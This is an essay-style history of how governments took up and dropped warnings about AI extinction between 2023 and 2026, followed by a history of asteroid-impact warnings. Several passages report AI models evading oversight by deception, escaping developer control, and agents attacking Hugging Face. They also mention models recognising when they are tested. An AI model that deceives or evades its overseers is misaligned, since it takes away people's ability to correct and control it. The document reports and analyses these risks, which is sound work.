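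Some researchers had rejected the division earlier. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither camp's picture of harm fits poorer countries, where misinformation may do far more damage than in rich ones.

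Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety research. They used titles and abstracts to classify the risks and remedies in 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. Ethics papers dealt far more with discrimination and people's inability to challenge automated decisions, and safety papers with self-improving systems and models whose stated reasoning is not their real reasoning. But both fields worked on making AI's decisions understandable, on unreliable benchmarks and on weak governance. Their language has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the cause may be that writers in both fields use the same AI tools. The overlap weakens the idea that attention to one field is always lost to the other. It does not refute the distraction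 argument, because only one of the two researchers classified the papers, and groups studying the same problem can still compete for the same grant.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the division between present and future with two other questions. They ask whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the pace at which organisations change. Many AI executives say yes to the first and no to the second. The three researchers are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe, give the same answers. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI say no to the first and yes to the second. Kapoor and his colleagues say yes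 to both. They expect rapid progress, want to measure how far AI can automate AI research, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to write a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil* about AI's present failings. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of it as something like a separate species. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) renamed the newsletter and announced that they would write less about present and near-term effects. Under the old division between present harms and speculative ones, they had moved to the speculative side, though they still did not accept the catastrophe claim.

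Their chart has a place for people who think AI will change nearly everything but doubt that it will escape control. It is also boundary-work. Kapoor and colleagues published it to launch their own research organisation, which they placed in the corner where both answers are yes. They labelled the executives' corner "technological determinism", a name that few of the people in it would choose.

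## How governments took up the warning, dropped it and returned to it

On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, read the White House press secretary a prediction that unless people stopped developing AI indefinitely, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place", and when he persisted she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist whom Russia had arrested.

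Doocy was quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. He had just asked about an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the transcript records no laughter at that question. Jean-Pierre cited the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with safety, civil rights and civil liberties, but she did not answer the prediction of extinction. She evidently felt no need to, which is how people treat a fringe claim. Still, some of the laughter was probably at Doocy's deadpan understatement, and she never called the prediction false.

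### From laughter to a declaration

Seven weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei focused on the nearer danger that within two or three years AI might help people make biological weapons. The senators treated the witnesses with respect, but they found it easier to discuss jobs and weapons than extinction.

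On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating that May's one-sentence statement almost word for word. Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI was already influencing policy. The speech is also good evidence that the warning was being treated as credible, because politicians rarely repeat in earnest a claim they expect their audience to ridicule.

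In November Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and Good had broken German codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit. The speech, the order and the declaration covered different parts of the catastrophe claim.

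| Document, 2023 | What it took from the claim | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 13 September | Catastrophe, as far as extinction | Nothing |
| Biden's executive order, 30 October | Capability and control, including models that evade human oversight by deception | Developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Control and catastrophe: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and "unintended issues of control" | Nothing, though the signatories promised to co-operate and meet again |

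None of the three gave a date for the danger. Like the open letter of 2015, the declaration did not mention extinction. It also listed bias and privacy among its concerns, so governments with very different worries could sign it. In a speech in London that day, Kamala Harris, the American vice president, extended the word "existential" to harms suffered by individuals. She asked "is that not existential for him?" about an old man thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm.

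Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, whose staff would test advanced models. The institutes were a firmer commitment than a declaration because they needed salaries and laboratories. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million to spend. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, the same sum Elon Musk had pledged to academic researchers nine years earlier. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

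### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and submit to audits, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement, helped draft the bill. Bareis and colleagues describe the bill's framing as alarmist and quote a passage about "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

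Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for risky purposes and would have imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

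These objections are to the remedy, and the governor's complaint that the bill missed some of the dangerous models suggests that he didn't think the warning was science fiction. Earlier that month, though, he had told a technology conference that he had to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones and couldn't solve for everything, which is closer to the distraction argument. California's AI companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and the veto message cannot show how much that influenced his decision.

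Legislators tried again with less demanding bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three later state bills, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and one from Michigan, put less weight on liability and more on transparency, and would require developers to publish how they assess and limit risks. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December.

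SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing over a billion dollars' damage, in a single incident. It lists a model escaping its developer's control as one way this could happen. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state law also treats a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a reportable safety incident, and that a 2026 federal draft left this out. So the idea of losing control of AI entered American law when the federal government had little interest in it. But the law's threshold is low enough that a legislator could vote for SB 53 without believing that AI might kill a large part of humanity.

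### The warning falls out of favour

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later JD Vance, now vice president, spoke at the third international summit, which France had renamed the AI Action Summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He gave two main reasons. The first was that heavy regulation could kill an industry that was just taking off. The second, the interest objection, was that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance added that not all safety concerns should be dropped.

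The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The British government's objection was almost the opposite of Vance's, saying that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change but would concentrate on protecting citizens from people who use AI against them, as part of a plan to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long. He told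 the centre to look at demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Replacing "safety" with "security" moves the danger from the machine to the person misusing it. Through this boundary-work, ministers removed the part of the warning about control from both institutes' names. The institutes' work changed much less, since both continued to test the most capable models. Judging the warning's standing by the names alone would therefore overstate how far it had fallen.

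"Doomer" became the government's word for the people left outside. In August 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were bunched together with similar scores. This was a fair point against the argument Bostrom had made famous, in which a single system suddenly jumps ahead, but Paul Christiano's gradual loss of control doesn't need a single leader. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks later spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", an accusation about money and motives that can't be tested by comparing models.

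Some of the warning's advocates thought they had helped to discredit it. In a January 2026 essay summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei thought that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He disliked the swing in attention from AI's risks to its opportunities just as much, because "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

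Congress did not always follow the White House. In the summer of 2025 Senate Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, at one point tying it to broadband funding. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Many senators were concerned about children, musicians and states' rights, so the vote is poor evidence of how seriously they took the risk of extinction, but it allowed state bills like SB 53 to proceed.

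### A report that prints its own disagreements

The governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific review chaired by Bengio. The first full edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit. It makes no policy recommendations. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, including nominees of thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

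The first International AI Safety Report described general agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape everyone's control. Its writers disagreed about the next several years: some thought such an outcome implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, reported the same agreement and the same dispute. It added that models had become better at the relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help, and that they more often recognised when someone was testing them, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

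Surveys had already shown that experts disagree, but each side could quote the figure it liked. Sceptical and worried experts both put their names to this report, so anyone who quotes it selectively can be corrected from the same text. A minister who calls loss of control a fantasy contradicts a document to which the government's own nominee contributed, and so does a campaigner who says scientists agree that AI will kill everyone. The report therefore makes it harder to dismiss the warning as fringe or to present it as established science. Bengio, the chair, is well known to be alarmed about AI, which might make a sceptic distrust his summary, though governments could object through their nominees on the panel.

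The protection works only on people who accept the report's authority. Vance gave his Paris speech two weeks after the first edition, and the United States declined to back the second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same split between international meetings, which turned to investment, sovereignty and adoption, and laws in several places, which were converging on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

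### The White House in 2026

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says Trump's officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security before a "remarkable shift" in Washington in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts a setback in late May, when the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order and then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

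That order asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models for up to thirty days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called it a fundamental change from a hands-off policy. The review is voluntary, however, and the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Officials had accepted that AI could be a formidable weapon for hackers, but not that it might escape everyone's control.

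The break-in at Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew their attention to that second possibility. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That forecast is about loss of control and includes a time frame, but the harm it describes is far smaller than extinction. Altman and Musk both supported him.

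Trump answered on Monday with six posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes his claim that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He compared it to climate change and the Russia investigation. He argued that a slowdown would please only China, that data centres would be the greatest engine of growth in history, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. Vance had suspected companies of wanting regulation because it would profit them. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

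Jean-Pierre, at the 2023 briefing, and Trump, in his 2026 posts, both refused to consider the claim on its merits. Jean-Pierre moved on after a few questions, but Trump spent much of a day on the subject and then phoned a technology conference to assure the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". By then the claim had too many powerful supporters to ignore. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief was calling for urgent action and the Security Council was preparing to meet on AI.

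His administration's actions soon diverged from his posts. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance said at the launch that he preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) proclaimed an era of "Super Intelligence", so the word Bostrom had used for the danger became an official name for the technology.

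A "Super Intelligence Force" followed in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It has no act of Congress backing that deadline, but it is asking more of the companies than von der Leyen did in her sentence about extinction.

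### Congress, California and who should set the pace

The September warnings did lead the two parties to co-operate. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI, and that two House members promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch". In their letter, the senators based their case on what the hacking agents had done to computer systems, and they did not cite extinction in the passages Solender quotes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its coalition partners, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, went further. In a letter to the Senate, they called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

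*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made a similar demand while attacking Amodei. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He concluded that Amodei should have less power. Karpf and the coalition were now arguing about who should act on the warning rather than whether to listen to it.

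Little of this became law. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and signalled that nothing would happen before a six-week recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By 4 December members of Congress had nevertheless put forward three much stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

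| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main power | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Approval before any advanced model is released | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
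| Republican backers | One | None | None formally |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, so CAISI could in effect forbid AI from improving itself unsupervised. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after eighteen months, which would be too late if Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is right.

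Stronger language has also lost supporters. In July, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the original FRONTIER Act in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That bill had three sponsors from each party, but Obernolte, its leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. The original had been part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act, which Bullock thought was the best federal framework yet but harmful as written, because it would have overridden state AI laws.

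California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, without waiting for Congress to act. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction. The years of warnings may still matter to the case, because a company will find it harder to call an escape unforeseeable when its own researchers have been publishing papers about the possibility.

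At the end of November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and set out what Anthropic would do voluntarily, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

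### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union's binding duties took effect while the warning was out of favour in Washington. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Loss of control is one of the four risks it requires them to assess, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code.

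European politicians did become less enthusiastic about regulation. At the Paris summit von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, and that same week the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law. But the EU would need a new statute to repeal the one it already had, whereas Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting rule with a signature. This legal difference explains much of why the warning's standing looks so much steadier in Brussels.

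China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2024 its national committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework that mentions AI seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The framework is more explicit than the Bletchley text, but it is only guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments of services offered to the public and mostly govern what chatbots may say. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about AI in September 2026, his concern was that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and he named Claude Mythos as an example. Trump was telling Americans that week that China would do nothing to hold AI back, and both men described the other's country as the main danger.

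## How asteroid impact went from a joke to a government programme

In 2023, when White House reporters laughed at a question about extinction by AI, the American government already had a programme against asteroid impacts, another threat that people used to find funny. An asteroid or comet more than a mile wide hits the Earth every few hundred thousand years and could end civilisation as we know it. One five to ten miles wide, large enough to wipe out most species, hits about every 100 million years. These estimates come from *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events he describes. He wanted governments to spend more on looking for asteroids, though he thought many other hazards more urgent.

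### Forty years of ignored warnings

In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the planet. Ralph Baldwin in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957 also saw that such an impact would be enormous but rare. According to Chapman, later experts added nothing fundamentally different. Watson, Baldwin and Öpik were eminent scientists, as Turing and Wiener were, and their warnings had just as little effect. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid heading for Earth, but that had no effect either.

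The evidence then improved as space probes photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and Apollo astronauts brought back moon rocks that scientists could date. Researchers could calculate how often objects hit the Earth and the Moon by counting the craters on surfaces of known age. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported a layer of the metal iridium in Italian rock, and argued that an asteroid six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs 65 million years ago.

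Chapman found no evidence that the Alvarez paper led to NASA's first study of the hazard, though it looks like the obvious cause. NASA's outside advisers proposed the subject at a retreat in June 1980, and Shoemaker chaired the agency's workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The participants compared the risk with other natural disasters and discussed destroying an approaching object with nuclear explosives. NASA never published their report. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished it. Some people had suspected instead that the talk of nuclear weapons had frightened the agency.

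Even scientists who studied the ancient impact were reluctant to discuss a future one. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison on the present-day impact hazard, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the past. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but not a talk. *Science* later declined to send out for review the pair's article on the hazard, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

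### Multiplying a small chance by a large loss

Chapman and Morrison compared asteroid impacts, which nobody alive had experienced, with floods and earthquakes by multiplying the chance of an impact in any one year by the number of people it would kill. The result is the average number of deaths a year over a very long time. Chapman puts it at "hundreds of deaths per year worldwide", similar to some ordinary natural hazards.

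He gives the odds behind this figure but not the death toll, so the table shows results for two assumed tolls. It also assumes one impact every 300,000 years, which fits his "every few 100,000 years".

| Deaths in one impact | Chance in any year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 300,000 | About 330 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 300,000 | About 3,300 |

Sagan and Ostro (1994) gave the larger death toll, as they thought an object 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people. Chapman's "hundreds" therefore implies a smaller disaster, and the answer could be wrong by a factor of ten even if all the arithmetic is correct.

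The average also hides the fact that large impacts kill nobody in nearly every year, but in a rare year one would kill a substantial part of humanity. Edward Teller, a physicist and one of the main inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told a conference in 1995 that mathematicians find it easy to multiply an impact's probability by its death toll, but that politicians mostly look at what may happen during their terms of office. When the British MP Lembit Öpik compared the danger from asteroids with that from Chernobyl, Times Higher Education's *Threats from deep space require deep thinking* (1999) objected that even if two dangers pose the same risk to an individual, that does not settle how much effort society should spend on each.

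Chapman accepted that a government might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. He objected only to the idea that the long average interval between impacts lets politicians leave the problem to their successors, since an impact is just as likely in one term as in the next.

### The giggle factor

Advocates called the ridicule they met the "giggle factor". SpaceNews reported that a workshop of social scientists defined it as ridicule by people who lack foresight, a definition that assumes the people laughing are wrong. Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts in a speech. Pete Worden, the Air Force officer who had arranged the speech, recalls in *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* that his colleagues told him something that happens every 50 million years could wait. He blamed the giggle factor among scientists and security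 officials for the lack of progress.

Congress was more receptive. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids faster and how to deflect or destroy them. Morrison chaired the group that studied the search. Its 1992 Spaceguard report proposed six telescopes, which would take 25 years to find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The group took the name Spaceguard from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, so it evidently did not think an association with science fiction would discredit it.

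NASA printed few copies of the report and issued no press release. Chapman blames this partly on the giggle factor. He also says that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought the search would compete with the basic research he preferred, and that some of the proposed defences were highly contentious politically.

Advocates tried several ways to be taken seriously. *Adroitly Avoiding Asteroids Clobber Coax Or Consume* (1995) describes scientists striving for mathematical rigour and dispassionate statements, and warns that most of the public does not understand negative exponents. Chapman and Morrison planned their article for *Scientific American* but decided it needed to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. They also concentrated on large asteroids and telescopes. Worden preferred to discuss smaller, more frequent impacts, because he thought focusing too much on dinosaur-killers had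 been counterproductive.

A poll from about 1993 suggests that the emphasis on telescopes was sensible. Paul Slovic, a leading researcher on how people perceive risk, found that only a quarter of the public had heard of the impact hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about the hazard, but wary of plans to act against it, especially military ones.

### Astronomers and weapons scientists

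The study of defences that Congress had requested took place in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Morrison (2003) recalls that it started badly. Teller's protégé Lowell Wood claimed that rocks only four metres wide hit the Earth about once a year and killed an average of hundreds of people annually. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that rocks that small do not get through the atmosphere. Nobody disputed this, but one weapons scientist after another then presented ways to shoot them down. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that the rocks were about the size of a ballistic missile.

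The organisers had kept journalists out, which made the journalists more suspicious. Newspapers asked whether veterans of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. Some critics also suspected the astronomers of wanting money for telescopes. The suspicion that they stood to gain from their warnings hurt both groups.

Felicity Mellor argued in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that the astronomers' stories had drawn them towards the weapons scientists. These were stories of technological rescue, in which a machine saves the Earth from an asteroid. Astronomers who told them needed such a machine, and the weapons scientists knew most about how to build one.

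By their own account, the astronomers resisted. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the Los Alamos report. At a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, Teller wanted to test nuclear explosives on real asteroids, and nearly everyone else opposed him. The closing statement recorded that "many of us" thought such tests could wait for a specific threat. Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in America, also objected that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. The astronomers influenced Teller too. By 1995 he had accepted their estimates of how often impacts occur, and their view that an asteroid must be about a kilometre across to cause a global disaster.

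Morrison's account shows that the astronomers disagreed with Teller, but Mellor's argument is about why they kept working with Teller's side. Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller. By mid-1998 a search programme using Air Force telescopes was making more than half of the world's asteroid discoveries, and the Center for Public Integrity (2013) found that Los Alamos scientists were still modelling nuclear blasts on asteroids. A simpler explanation for this collaboration is that Congress had asked for a study of defences and few people besides the weapons scientists knew how to hit a fast object in space. Because Congress's orders and the stories about asteroids came at the same time, this history cannot show how much the stories contributed.

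### A comet hits Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. The impacts were a clear example of a focusing event, one that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Before the last fragment had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

The plan still led to nothing at first. Shoemaker, again overcommitted, delivered it nearly a year late, when public fascination had faded and Congress had changed hands. The plan called for a ten-year search costing about $60 million. NASA passed it on but recommended against starting the search because money was short, and Congress held no hearings. NASA later adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the hazardous asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, but provided little new money for it.

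### The false alarm of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) explains what went wrong.

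Marsden gave a predicted distance and a margin of error. Other astronomers treated that margin as a circle, compared its area with that of the Earth, and calculated a chance of impact of at least one in a thousand. But the region the asteroid might pass through was an ellipse more than a thousand times as long as it was wide, and all of it missed the Earth. Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked this out within hours. "That's zero folks," Yeomans wrote to colleagues. Marsden would not withdraw his warning that night, but the next day astronomers found images of the asteroid from 1990. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" after the images showed that the asteroid would miss by nearly a million kilometres.

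Observations published more than two months before the announcement were enough to rule out a collision, but nobody had the job of doing the calculation. Many journalists credited old photographs with ruling it out and concluded that science had worked, which Chapman calls a myth.

Chapman thought the astronomers lost some credibility over the false alarm, but the hazard itself came to be taken more seriously. Asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of the public's messages to the head of NASA, after a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. In May Carl Pilcher, the NASA official responsible for the search, promised a House subcommittee that the agency would carry it out within about a decade, and in July NASA announced an office for it. The agency said it had doubled its spending from about $1.5 million a year, though Chapman thought the search needed twice as much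 again.

XF11 was only one of the reasons asteroid impact became a government programme. NASA already had the goal on paper, Pilcher was already trying to increase the agency's interest, and two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer. But the episode is good evidence that a false alarm need not discredit a warning. Astronomers corrected this one in a day, before anyone had spent money on it. The general danger had also never depended on XF11, since the chance that some undiscovered asteroid of that size would hit within the same thirty years was about 1 in 10,000 both before and after the announcement.

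### Procedures and scales

Marsden had got into trouble by announcing too soon, so astronomers had to decide how to announce the next possible impact. In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He asked colleagues to check his work, waited two weeks and put the paper on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found it and accused him of a cover-up, and newspapers picked up the story.

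That June a workshop in Turin drafted voluntary procedures for checking a prediction before its release. It also endorsed the Torino Scale, created by Richard Binzel of MIT, which combines an object's size and its chance of impact into a number from 0 to 10. Astronomers revised the scale in 2005 to communicate the risk better, MIT News reported. An object rated 2 had been described as "meriting concern" and now merited only the attention of astronomers, according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*. Marsden objected that a useful scale had to show how uncertain the orbit was. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, describe how people confused two hazard scales when discussing an asteroid called NT7.

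Mellor (2010), in *Negotiating uncertainty*, was more critical of such numbers. She argued that asteroid scientists used quantitative estimates of risk to manage uncertain claims, even where the estimates could mislead, and that journalists usually accepted the scientists' framing. The XF11 affair partly supports her argument, since "one in a thousand" sounded exact and was wrong. Chapman, who works in the field, makes a similar criticism. Chodas calculated the odds of an impact as less than 1 in 10 to the power of 300, but a programming error is vastly more likely than that, so Chapman thinks it irresponsible to insist on any odds smaller than about one in a billion.

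### From DART to 2024 YR4

NASA began co-ordinating planetary defence in 2016, according to Blackwell's summary of the agency's official history. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed the asteroid's orbit without a nuclear explosive. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that this was the first sign most people had seen, outside films, that NASA was serious about the problem.

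The next test came in January 2025, when the international alert system was activated for the first time. Longreads' *What Happens Once We Spot the Asteroid That Will Hit Earth* (2025) reports that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in roughly eight years, a figure that later fell to practically zero. The initial odds were about thirty times as high as those astronomers had wrongly inferred for XF11, though 2024 YR4 was far smaller. NASA already had statements that officials had approved. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) reports that much of the media's questioning was about whose job it would be to launch a defence, which suggests that reporters took the threat seriously.

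Some of the old suspicion remains. The Spectator's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the geekoisie* said the military-industrial complex would probably benefit from the scare. But impact scientists now also have to deal with fringe claims about their own subject. In *Preventing and correcting spread of misinformation about near-Earth objects* (2026), Boslough, Brown and colleagues, including Morrison and Chodas, worry that people who distrust impact scientists might ignore an order to evacuate. They describe false reports that last for hours, flawed papers that take years to correct and myths that persist for a century, and they think AI now spreads all of these faster.

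Boslough and colleagues mainly criticise the theory that an exploding comet devastated North America 12,900 years ago. Its supporters accuse mainstream scientists of suppressing the evidence and getting rich. Boslough and colleagues call the theory fringe, but they also give a physical argument against it. An explosion that damaged a whole continent would have to happen about 500 kilometres up, where there is too little air to make a comet explode. Scientists whom officials once laughed at now judge which impact claims are fringe, and they can support their judgments with physics that others can check.

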